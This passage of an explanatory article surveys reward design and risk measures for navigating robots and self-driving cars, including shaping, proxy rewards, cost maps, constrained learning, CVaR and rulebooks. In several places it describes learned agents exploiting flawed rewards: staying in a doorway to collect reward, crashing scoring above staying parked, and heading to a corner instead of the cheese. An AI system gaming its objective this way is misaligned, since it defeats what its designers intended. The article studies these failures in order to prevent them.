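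*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that adding a term of any other form may change the best policy for the worse, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus for approaching the goal, with no penalty for moving away, might do no harm in a building where the robot can never turn back, but nothing guarantees that in general.

### Where the cancellation is incomplete

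Many practical rewards come close to this form without matching it. The progress reward that Monaci and colleagues used, quoted earlier, charges for retreat as much as it pays for approach, but it leaves the discount factor out of the difference. If d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on are the robot's distances from the goal, the discounted total of the progress term is then

$$d_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(d_1 + \gamma d_2 + \gamma^2 d_3 + \dots)$$

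Apart from a constant, this is the same penalty for distance at every step, reduced to about a hundredth of its size when γ is 0.99. A robot rewarded this way for straight-line progress would still slightly prefer to wait behind the wall, but an arrival bonus of a fraction of a point would overcome that preference. Their bonus is far larger, and they use path distance, which avoids the trap anyway.

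A more serious gap appears when a training run ends. The cancellation leaves a term for the robot's final position, which shrinks to zero only if the run continues, and many runs end at a collision or when time is up. Without discounting, a robot that covers 9 m of a 10 m trip and then crashes keeps 9 points of progress reward. A robot that covers 4 m, stops for people blocking the corridor and is still waiting when time runs out keeps 4 points, 5 fewer than the robot that crashed. A designer can close the gap by setting the potential to 0 in every final state, including crashes and timeouts. Both robots then receive 10 points of progress reward, and their totals differ only by the collision penalty.

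With these details right, a progress reward neither adds danger nor removes the danger caused by omissions in the rest of the reward. On the 10 m trip past a person, with steps of 0.25 m, a bonus of 10 for arrival and no term for clearance, the robot earns the same progress reward whether it brushes past her or gives her half a metre. If the wider route takes one more step, discounting reduces the value of the arrival bonus by about 0.07, so the policy that maximises reward is to brush past her.

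The theorem also applies only to the best policy. Training usually stops well before it finds that policy, so two robots trained for the same number of hours with different potentials may learn quite different behaviour.

### Treating a means as an end

Designers often reward a robot for reaching useful intermediate places, such as a doorway or a waypoint. Marklund and colleagues show that this can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though a person heading for the same goal would also want to reach those places.

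Their example has three states, which we can picture as a delivery robot waiting at a depot, standing in a customer's doorway and handing over a parcel. At each step in the depot, the robot has a small chance ε of getting an order and moving to the doorway. It loses 1 point for standing in the doorway because it is in the way. From there it can stay, or hand over the parcel, earn a large reward M and return to the depot.

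If ε is 0.02 and M is 20, an order arrives every 50 steps on average, so a full cycle takes 52 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or 0.37 per step. A designer who wants to encourage the robot to reach the doorway might give it 1 point per step there instead of deducting 1. Delivering parcels then earns 21 points per cycle, or 0.40 per step, while staying in the doorway earns 1 per step. The robot therefore stays in the doorway and never delivers the parcel. Under the true reward it loses 1 point at every step, the lowest average the environment allows.

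To state the general result, Marklund and colleagues use the *value* of a state, which measures how much reward a person can expect to follow from being there, compared with the long-run average. The doorway has a negative reward but a high value, because a delivery comes next. They consider proxies that blend the true reward with the value,

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V$$

where β measures how far the proxy confuses the two. Their theorem is that for any fixed amount of confusion, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the best policy for the proxy stay in the intermediate state forever.

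This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' finding that a designer can use any potential, including the value. Their formula rewards the *change* in potential, so the robot earns points on entering the doorway and cannot earn more by staying. A blended proxy rewards the *level* at every step, so the robot keeps earning points while it stays there. The penalty for distance at every step also depends on a level, which is why it left the robot waiting behind a wall.

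The theorem assumes that the robot maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. If future rewards are discounted instead, the outcome depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, the discounted proxy reward totals 10 points for staying in the doorway and about 22 for delivering, so the robot delivers. At 0.99, the totals are 100 and about 60, so it stays. A higher discount factor solved the problem for the robot behind the wall, but here it causes the failure. A designer therefore can't choose a discount factor that is safe in both cases without knowing the layout and the rewards.

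Marklund and colleagues proved the theorem only for their three-state example. They suggest the problem is likely wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to stay in. Navigation often fits this description, because a robot typically reaches its goal once per trip but can stand near the goal for as long as the trip lasts.

The confusion can also arise when nobody writes the reward by hand. In a common method, a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one, and software infers a reward from the choices. The software treats each choice as a judgement of only what happens in the clip, but people also think about what comes next. Someone comparing a robot that rolls up to the right door with one that rolls into an empty corridor will prefer the first, even though neither robot has delivered anything.

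Marklund and colleagues model a person who judges a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. They consider pairs of single-move clips that begin in the same state. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the inferred reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example, a robot trained on this reward stays in the doorway even when M is only slightly above 1. Longer clips produce a blend of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

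This result concerns a mathematical model of human choice, but a similar failure has occurred in practice. Marklund and colleagues point to agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018 using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### When the training world differs from the real one

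None of these results address differences between the simulator and the real world. If a simulator allows something that a real building does not, such as the sliding along walls described earlier, the best policy in the simulator may depend on it, even with a perfectly designed progress reward.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020) measured how much this distorted the comparison between agents. Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m room, scanned it in 3D and ran nine trained agents both in the scanned copy and on a real wheeled robot. In simulation, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time. On the real robot, which stopped when it touched an obstacle, their success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

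The researchers then tried different simulator settings and found the closest match with sliding switched off and no simulated wheel error, which raised the correlation to 0.844. The original settings had no wheel error either, so the change seems to come from switching off sliding. The new figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine agents and the same room on which they reported the result. A run could include many collisions and still count as a success, because the researchers stopped it only after 40, to protect the robot.

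The evidence is mixed on whether training with sliding always makes a robot worse. Among the agents in this experiment that used an ordinary colour camera, the one trained with sliding took the most efficient routes on the real robot, scoring 0.61 on success weighted by path length against 0.33 and 0.44 for the other two. Those two had also trained with simulated wheel error, so sliding may not explain the difference.

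Monaci and colleagues found a clearer case in 2025, using agents that had to find the place shown in a photograph. The success rate of the agent described earlier fell to 54.6% when they switched sliding off, but an agent of the same design that had trained entirely without sliding succeeded in only 31.7% of runs. After some further training without sliding, the first agent reached 65.7%.

Their explanation is that an untrained agent without sliding keeps getting stuck, so it rarely gets close enough to the goal to learn what it looks like from nearby. Sliding helps the agent get past walls, which gives its vision more to learn from. A stronger agent, already trained to compare images, did not need this help. It succeeded in 81.7% of runs when trained without sliding, but only 59.5% when trained with sliding and tested without it. For both agents, scores measured with sliding on greatly overstated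 what they could do without it.

A robot can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure now usually called *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in thousands of mazes, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent navigated skilfully to the top right corner and ignored the cheese. The agent had always been rewarded for reaching the cheese, but nothing in training distinguished that from reaching the corner. In a similar game with a coin at the far end of each level, they placed the coin at random in 2% to 11% of the training levels, and the agent ignored it less often as that share rose. A delivery robot that has only found its charging dock at the end of a corridor could make the same mistake after someone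 moves the dock, and no change to its progress reward would prevent it.

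## Putting a price on danger

Designers usually repair a length-only objective by adding danger to it at a price. The planner then minimises

$$\text{total cost} = \text{length} + w \times \text{danger}$$

where w is the weight on danger. Penalties in a reward do the same for a learning robot. "Danger" can be anything the software can calculate, such as closeness to a wall or the number of people the robot passes at arm's length. The sum is easy to optimise and it does move the robot away from the pillar. But the designer has to decide how many metres of driving a given amount of danger is worth, and many published weights imply answers that few people would give if asked directly.

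### How a cost map spreads danger over the floor

To keep planned routes away from obstacles, Nav2 uses *inflation*, which raises the cost of free cells near them. The rule appears in the source code by Marder-Eppstein and Lu, in *inflation_layer.hpp*. Let d be a cell's distance from the nearest obstacle and r the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline. Then

$$\text{cost}(d) = 252\,e^{-k(d-r)} \quad \text{for } d > r$$

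where k is the decay rate. The software applies the formula out to a chosen distance, the inflation radius, and adds nothing beyond it. The scale's fixed values, which a programmer writing as congleetea (2018), in *Costmap*, lists, are 254 for a cell containing an obstacle and 253 for a cell within r of one, where the robot's centre cannot be without a collision.

For the round robot with a radius of 0.3 m, d − r is the clearance. The program drops fractions, so a few cells have the following values if the inflation radius is wide enough to include them all.

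| Clearance at the cell | Cost with k = 10 | Cost with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 152 | 216 |
| 0.1 m | 92 | 186 |
| 0.2 m | 34 | 138 |
| 0.5 m | 1 | 56 |

Nav2 calls k the "cost scaling factor", which is misleading because the minus sign in the formula means a larger factor lowers the costs. An engineer who raises it to make the robot more careful will make it less careful.

Planners can combine these costs with route length in different ways. Suppose a metre driven through cells of cost 252 counts as two metres, and lower costs add proportionally less. For the 10 m trip around the pillar, compare routes of the same shape as before, two straight stretches joined by an arc. If the inflation radius is 2 m, the lowest-cost route of this shape depends on the decay rate.

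| Decay rate k | Clearance of the cheapest route | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 m | 10.20 m |
| 10 | 0.33 m | 10.26 m |
| 5 | 0.56 m | 10.37 m |
| 3 | 0.80 m | 10.52 m |

With fast decay, the penalty has almost vanished 20 cm from the pillar, so going wider barely reduces it further, whereas with slow decay, going wider still reduces it at much greater distances. The decay rate matters more here than the size of the penalty. At k = 10, doubling the penalty moves the route outward by only about 7 cm, while halving k moves it by 23 cm.

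The inflation radius can override both settings. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* gives a default decay rate of 10 and a default radius of 0.55 m, measured from the obstacle. For this robot, the penalty therefore stops at a clearance of 0.25 m. The optimal route then runs along that edge, and lowering k to 5 or 3 does not move it, because the penalty is already zero further out. For a robot with a radius of 0.5 m, the same default would leave a penalty band only 5 cm wide. Nav2's *Legacy Inflation Layer Parameters* gives the same two defaults for the older implementation of inflation.

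A cost map can also encode a custom, such as keeping to one side. Nav2's *Asymmetric Inflation Layer Parameters* describes a variant that encourages this by using separate decay rates for obstacles to the left and right of the planned path. Like the basic cost map, though, all these formulas treat a person and a pillar alike.

### Every weight sets an exchange rate

Suppose a bolder route saves time worth T points and adds a probability p of a collision that would lower the robot's total by C points. The bolder route has the higher expected score whenever

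$$p < T / C$$

Raising the penalty tenfold makes the acceptable risk roughly ten times smaller, but no finite penalty makes it zero. Accepting some risk is not a fault in itself, since a person who crosses a road to buy milk does the same. The size of the ratio between reward and penalty is what matters, and a designer can calculate it before training.

In *HEIGHT*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to drive robots through crowded rooms with furniture. The reward is 20 for reaching the goal, 4 for each metre of progress, −20 for a collision and −0.025 for each 0.1-second step. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or has taken 491 steps.

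A robot 5 m from the goal earns 20 points for arriving and 20 for the progress it makes on the way. If it collides at once, it gets −20 and misses those 40 points, leaving it about 60 points worse off. Saving 100 steps, or 10 seconds, gains it 2.5 points. Ignoring discounting, that saving justifies a collision risk of up to 2.5/60, or about 4%. A collision lowers the total reward by as much as four minutes of delay.

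The other terms change this figure in some situations. At each step within 0.25 m of a person or obstacle, the robot receives no progress reward and a penalty equal to the shortfall in metres. If it drives past someone at a distance of 0.1 m for 20 steps at its top speed of 0.5 m per second, it loses 3 points in penalties and 4 in progress reward, far more than the 2.5 points it gains by saving 100 steps. The 4% rate therefore applies to risks that the robot can take without driving close to anyone for long, such as passing a doorway at full speed when somebody might step out.

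If the progress term is suspended near obstacles, a robot that retreats from the goal within 0.25 m of a wall is not penalised for the lost distance, but it receives the usual reward if it regains that distance in the open. The gains and losses no longer cancel as they do under potential-based shaping, although Liu and colleagues report no robot that exploited the imbalance.

A more recent reward puts a lower price on people. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, trained a policy called JESSI that drives from laser scans. The main part of its reward gives 1 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle. If p is the share of runs that hit someone and the rest all arrive, the average score is

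$$(1-p) \times 1 - 0.5\,p = 1 - 1.5\,p$$

Under this scoring, a robot that stands still gets 0, so driving scores better on average as long as fewer than two in three runs hit a person. For collisions with walls and furniture, driving scores better as long as they happen in fewer than 95% of runs.

This assumes that a collision ends the run, as it does in the tests. If it did not, a robot could hit one person, carry on to the goal and still finish with 0.5. The reward also has smaller terms. One deducts up to 0.025 per step for coming within 0.2 m of a person, and another penalises fast turning. A third rewards progress, which further favours driving over standing still. Its weight is 0.03, which adds 0.3 over a 10 m trip if the researchers measured progress in metres.

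### When a crash scores better than staying parked

Comparisons of this kind come from Knox, Allievi and colleagues' *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They examined the rewards in 19 publications on learning to drive, including every such paper they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They proposed eight checks that, in most cases, a designer can make without training a policy.

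| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of for results |
| Order of preference | Of two drives, the one that people agree is worse scores higher |
| Tolerance of risk | The reward accepts more risk than people do |
| Loopholes | A trained policy has a bad habit that raises its score |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out a result that people care about |
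| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward to make the policy perform better |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the rules for ending a run |

Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. Eight of those 13 were among the ten publications they studied in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

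One test of the rewards' order of preference compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that never leaves its parking space. The scores could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of them, although one of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

One example is the reward from CARLA, a driving simulator released in 2017, which gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore cancels out only 0.02 mm of progress. Knox and colleagues calculated that a 1 km trip would score about 501 points if the car crashed halfway, 0 if it stayed parked and 1,003 if it arrived. This reward still discourages crashing, because a crash ends the run and forfeits the second half of the trip, but it gives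 the car no incentive to stay parked when it cannot drive safely.

The two remaining rewards rank the crash last, so for these the question is how much risk they accept. Knox and colleagues looked for the *indifference point*, the mixture of successful trips and crashes that scores the same as never setting out. For LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving among pedestrians, a successful trip scores −31.42. Staying parked scores −120 because of a charge for time, and a crash halfway scores about −2,342. (Their appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and only that value produces their published result.) If q is the share of trips that succeed,

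$$-31.42\,q - 2342\,(1-q) = -120$$

which gives q = 0.962, or about 25 successful trips for each crash. With trips of 40 m, that is one collision per 1.02 km. A penalty in the thousands looks severe, but each successful trip earns almost 89 points more than staying parked, and 25 short trips are enough to pay for a crash.

Under the other reward, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, one collision per 0.11 km is acceptable. Even LeTS-Drive's reward would favour driving with a crash rate about 2,000 times what Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for a legally drunk US driver aged 16 or 17, based on collisions reported to the police.

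These comparisons are approximate. Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of several trips, and they ignored discounting. Police reports also miss small bumps that a simulator would count. But these limitations are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

There is little sign of improvement since then. In 2024, Ahmed Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed rewards for automated driving and found that researchers often formulated the separate objectives inadequately and combined them without regard to the driving situation. Their review was qualitative, so it has no figure to compare with seven out of nine.

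The two newer rewards for indoor robots each score crashing above standing still in some cases but not others. Under HEIGHT's reward, a robot that crashes halfway through a 5 m trip at top speed scores 10 − 20 − 1.25 = −11.25, slightly better than the −12.3 for standing still until time runs out. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still is better, at about −2.5 against −5.2 for the crash. Under JESSI's reward, standing still scores 0, which is better than the −0.35 for hitting a person halfway through a 10 m trip but worse than the 0.10 for hitting a wall instead.

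### Training signals or statements of value

The researchers who chose these numbers could reply that they never meant them as judgements of what a collision is worth. Designers use a reward to produce good behaviour and adjust it until it does. Liu and colleagues say their coefficients indicate the priority of each part of the task and "can be tuned".

JESSI's results support this reply. Three versions of the policy hit people in 0.0% to 0.3% of runs in the more cluttered of two simulated tests, far below two in three. An indifference point is the highest collision rate that would still score better than staying put. It doesn't predict what a trained robot will do, because a robot that can reach its goal without hitting anyone scores higher by doing so, and slowing down or moving aside is usually enough. The simulated people could also see and avoid the robot in the tests, though not during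 training.

JESSI also has a safeguard outside the reward. Before each move, the software uses the latest laser scan to restrict the available speeds and turns, so that the robot's next position does not overlap anything the scan detected. Van Der Meer and colleagues tested a simpler policy with and without this restriction, which they combined with a matching change in how the policy selected actions. With both changes, collisions with obstacles fell from 12.6% of runs to 1.5%, while timeouts rose from 0.9% to 5.4%. A hard limit like this can hide the effects of a low collision penalty as long as the limit works.

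How the reward weighs collisions against progress matters more when a crowd leaves the robot no easy way through, because the robot then has to choose between waiting and risking a collision. HEIGHT's policy collided in 3% of simulated runs with up to four people in the room, and in 22% with 10 to 14 people. The reward alone cannot account for that rise. Four in five of the moving people ignored the robot, and many collisions happened when someone turned suddenly or when people blocked nearly every path.

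Numbers tuned by results also depend on the conditions they were tuned under. Knox and colleagues learned how eight rewards were designed, and all eight designs had involved trial and error. They note that a reward tuned this way may fit one learning method and one length of training, and may have unknown effects under other conditions. Designers also tend to train for longer after settling on a reward. Pan and colleagues' merging cars show the risk of such changes, since they stopped on the slip road only when the network was large.

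Robots crash often early in training, so a realistic penalty, if severe, can teach a robot that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but suggest two remedies. The designer can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. JESSI's training included something like the first remedy: the network spent about ten minutes copying an existing planner before it learned from rewards. Its designers did this to get the robot moving toward the goal, but they kept the low penalty for hitting people.

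Knox and colleagues suggest that designers who want the reward to reflect their values express every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, saving 10 seconds is worth about 5.6 cents, which would justify a risk of death of roughly one in 200 million. A bump from a slow indoor robot is far less serious. If it is as bad as losing 100 dollars, saving 10 seconds justifies a bump risk of about 0.06%, compared with the 4% implied by HEIGHT's reward. People may dispute either valuation, but using money makes both explicit.

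### Good compromises that no weighted sum selects

Some sensible routes are ones the robot will never choose, whatever weight the designer gives to danger. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes across a busy lobby, and the designer measures danger by the number of people the robot passes closely.

| Route | Length | Close passes | Length + w × close passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the middle | 20 m | 10 | 20 + 10w |
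| Along the side | 26 m | 5 | 26 + 5w |
| Through the back corridor | 30 m | 0 | 30 |

Each route is on the Pareto frontier, since none is both shorter and safer than another. The side route scores better than the middle only if w is above 1.2, and better than the corridor only if w is below 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a planner that minimises the sum will never choose the side route. When w rises above 1, the robot switches straight from ten close passes to none.

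In 1997 Indraneel Das and John Dennis explained this geometrically. Each route can be plotted as a point, with length on one axis and danger on the other. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler toward the origin until it rests on the last point or points, with the weight setting the ruler's angle. The ruler never rests on the side route, because that point is farther from the origin than the line joining the other two. They also showed that evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced compromises, which is one reason tuning weights by hand is frustrating. An engineer can change a weight many times with no effect before one more small change sends the robot down another corridor.

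Whether this matters depends on the true objective. If every close pass is equally bad and every extra metre is equally inconvenient, the weighted sum correctly rules out the side route, because if avoiding the first five close passes justifies 6 extra metres, avoiding the next five must justify 4. But people's concerns often aren't proportional to the number of close passes or the extra distance. The lobby's users may hardly notice five close passes but complain about ten, and a customer may not mind a 26 m route but object to anything much longer.

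Knox and colleagues compare two automated taxis. One always stops halfway to the destination, while the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. A reward proportional to progress scores them equally, but the researchers would much prefer the second. They also note that success may require meeting several conditions at once, such as arriving and not colliding, and that a sum of separate terms can misrepresent this requirement.

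Nils Wilde, Stephen Smith and Javier Alonso-Mora proposed minimising a *weighted maximum* instead, so that a route's score is its worst weighted concern. Measure length as the number of metres beyond the shortest route, and multiply the number of close passes by a weight u:

$$\text{score} = \max(\text{extra length},\; u \times \text{close passes})$$

With u = 1, the middle route scores 10, the side route 6 and the corridor 10, so the robot takes the side route. It takes the middle route when u is below 0.6 and the corridor when u is above 2. The robot now takes each of the three routes for some value of u. In simulation, Wilde and colleagues found that this method produced a wider range of trade-offs than weighted sums.

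The maximum ignores every concern except the worst. With u = 1, a route with 6 m of extra length and no close passes would score the same as the side route, which has five close passes. A designer can break such ties by adding a small weighted sum of all the concerns.

Using a maximum also makes planning harder. With a sum, if two partial routes reach the same doorway, the planner can discard the one with the higher score, because whatever follows adds the same amount to both. With a maximum, it may need to keep both. Suppose one partial route has 4 m of extra length and no close passes, and the other has no extra length and four close passes. If the rest of the route from the doorway adds 3 m, they finish with scores of 7 and 4. If it adds three close passes instead, they finish with 4 and 7. The number of partial routes to remember can grow quickly in a large building, so Wilde and colleagues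 also developed faster approximate versions of their planning method, though the designer still has to choose u.

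## Setting limits on danger, and robots that stop moving

A designer can set a limit on danger and have the robot take the shortest route within it, rather than adding danger to the route's length as a weighted penalty. In the lobby with three routes, the limit might be five close passes. That rules out the middle route (20 m, ten passes) and leaves the side route (26 m, five passes) and the back corridor (30 m, none). The robot then takes the side route because it is shorter, although no weighted sum of length and close passes would select it. The result depends on whether the limit applies to every trip or only to the average, and on what the robot does when no route satisfies it.

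### A price that adjusts itself

Learning robots usually work with limits on averages. The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman that *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still cites. The robot looks for the policy that solves

$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}[\text{length}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] \le d$$

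where 𝔼 means the average over many trips and d is the limit. A common method turns this back into a weighted sum, but lets the software adjust the weight, known as the *multiplier* λ. The robot minimises length + λ × harm, and after each batch of trips the software updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{harm} - d)\big)$$

Here η is a small step size. If the robot caused more harm than the limit allows, λ rises and the penalty for harm increases. If it caused less, λ falls and the robot gives more weight to short routes again. λ cannot go below zero because a negative value would reward harm.

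In the lobby, take a limit of five close passes on average, a step size of 0.08 and an update after every trip.

| Trip | λ before the trip | Cheapest route | Close passes | λ after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Middle | 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Middle | 10 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Middle | 10 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Back corridor | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Middle | 10 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | Back corridor | 0 | 0.8 |

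From the third trip on, the robot alternates between the two extreme routes. These trips average five close passes and 25 m, which meets the limit and is 1 m shorter than always taking the side route. But every second trip has ten close passes, twice the limit. To protect the people in the lobby on every trip, a designer has to apply the limit to each trip rather than to the average.

The first three trips also exceed the limit, because a multiplier that starts at zero rises only after the robot has done too much harm. This matters little in a simulator, but in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected more training to move into the real world, because simulators struggle to reproduce things like interaction with people. They proposed constrained learning as the standard way to study safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a set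 of simulated tasks for measuring progress. Packt Hub, a trade publication, counted 18 environments in Safety Gym and quoted OpenAI's argument that, with limits, designers can pick outcomes and "let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

The algorithms did not always achieve those outcomes. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) reported that Safety Gym showed the limits of Constrained Policy Optimization, a method he had helped develop four years earlier.

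More recent work often adds a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to a violation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested filters on Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built as the successor to Safety Gym. It reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, while the robot does its task at least as well as with ordinary constrained learning. The filter must be permissive enough, however, because blocking too many safe actions would make the robot worse at its task.

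A filter also needs a reliable way to identify dangerous actions. JESSI restricts each move in a similar way, but some simulated runs still ended in a collision with an obstacle.

### Limits on the chance of a collision

For a single collision, it is more natural to limit the probability than the average count of harm. A *chance constraint* sets an upper bound on the probability that something bad happens. Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams applied chance constraints to path planning among obstacles in 2011.

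The bound has to cover the right stretch of time. If each of the 100 steps on the 10 m trip carries a 1% risk of collision and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The risks of successive steps are often not independent. If a collision depends only on whether one person is about to turn round, the 100 steps may share a single risk, and the total may be close to 1%. The designer therefore can't tell from a limit on each step whether the trip is fairly safe or more likely than not to end in a collision.

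A single risk limit for the whole route avoids this. The chance that at least one step ends in a collision is never greater than the sum of the steps' separate risks, whether or not those risks are independent. If the planner keeps that sum below 1%, the chance of a collision on the trip also stays below 1%.

The planner can also allocate more of the risk budget to the steps that need it. Suppose the robot, 0.6 m wide, drives through the middle of a doorway 1.3 m wide, leaving 0.35 m on each side. With a sideways error of 0.1 m (one standard deviation, as in the pillar example), the risk of touching the frame is about 0.05% at each step. Dividing a 1% budget equally would allow only 0.01% per step, so the robot could not go through. If the doorway takes eight steps and the rest of the route is open floor, the total risk is about 0.4%, so a planner that tracks the total can let the robot through.

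Risk also accumulates across trips. A robot that uses its whole 1% risk budget on each of 100 independent trips has a 63% chance of at least one collision, so a company with a large fleet needs a much smaller budget per trip than a laboratory does.

### The average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision without accounting for its severity. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) points out that raising a cost that already exceeds the threshold has no effect on the constraint, so a collision that scratches a pillar counts the same as one that breaks a leg.

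They illustrate the danger with *value at risk*, the lowest cost that a robot exceeds with probability no greater than α. One option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At an α of 30%, the value at risk is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it chooses the second option, despite the 20% chance of a cost of ten billion.

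*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, takes the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes instead:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_s \, ds$$

Suppose the penalty for route A is 60 on 99 runs out of 100 and 1,060 on the other, when something goes badly wrong. The penalty for route B is always 75.

| Measure | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
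| Average cost | 70 | 75 | A |
| Value at risk, 5% | 60 | 75 | A |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | 260 | 75 | B |
| Worst case | 1,060 | 75 | B |

The worst five runs of route A are the disaster and four ordinary runs, so their average is (1,060 + 4 × 60) / 5 = 260. The designer still has to choose α. In this example, route A has the lower CVaR only if α is above two thirds, and 5% is well below that.

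Majumdar and Pavone set out six requirements for a sensible measure of risk. They imagined an agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit to cover the costs the robot might cause. One requirement is that if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit should be at least as large. CVaR, the average and the worst case meet all six.

Adding the variance of the cost to its average, a common way to discourage risk, fails this requirement. In their example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but its cost varies more. The sum is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimising it chooses the second.

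CVaR can make a robot's decisions inconsistent when it makes them in sequence. Suppose the robot accepts a trip if the average cost of the worst two thirds of outcomes is at most 100, and it won't know which of two corridors is open until it gets there. The left corridor costs 110, 90 or 90 with equal probability, so its worst two thirds average 100. The right corridor always costs 100. If each corridor is equally likely to be open, the six equally likely costs are 110, 100, 100, 100, 90 and 90, and the worst four average 102.5. The robot therefore refuses to set out, even though it would accept the trip if it knew which corridor was open, whichever one that was.

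Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working back from the end of the trip, which removes the contradiction. They acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### Ranking the rules

Limits can also conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a lane marking to keep its distance from a parked van. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the automated-car company nuTonomy handled such conflicts by ranking its rules.

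Each rule in a *rulebook* scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. When the rules are in a single order, the planner compares two routes on the highest rule first and moves down only if they tie. In one experiment, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when the order was reversed. Designers can also leave two rules unranked, and then the software may choose either behaviour.

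When every route breaks some rule, a car following a rulebook takes the route that breaks the rules least. Censi and colleagues tested this by giving the planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly toward the car. At 9.5 m per second, with braking limited to 3.5 m per second squared, the car needed about 13 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because this gave the car more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding others, the car stayed in its lane, even though this meant a faster impact with the vehicle driving the wrong way.

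The second plan follows from the ranking. No improvement on a lower rule can make up for even the slightest loss on a higher one, so the planner would reject the swerve however much gentler it was. Reasonable people could disagree with that order. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate.

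A ranking can't specify how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. If clearance ranks above length, a robot will take a detour of any length to gain another centimetre of clearance. A threshold helps. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule, for example, counts only the shortfall below a set distance. Similarly, a rule that counts only close passes beyond the fifth, ranked above length, selects the side route across the lobby. But if the otherwise best route falls 1 cm short of the clearance threshold and another meets it with a detour of a kilometre, the robot still takes the detour. A weighted sum can combine rules of equal rank, but it brings back the exchange rates between them that the ranking avoided.

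If the top rule is to minimise the chance of hurting anyone, and every metre of driving carries a tiny chance of doing so, the best-ranked plan is to stay parked. Majumdar and Pavone make the same point about planning for the worst case, remarking that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

The number of rules also grows quickly. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including cases such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

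### Why robots freeze in crowds

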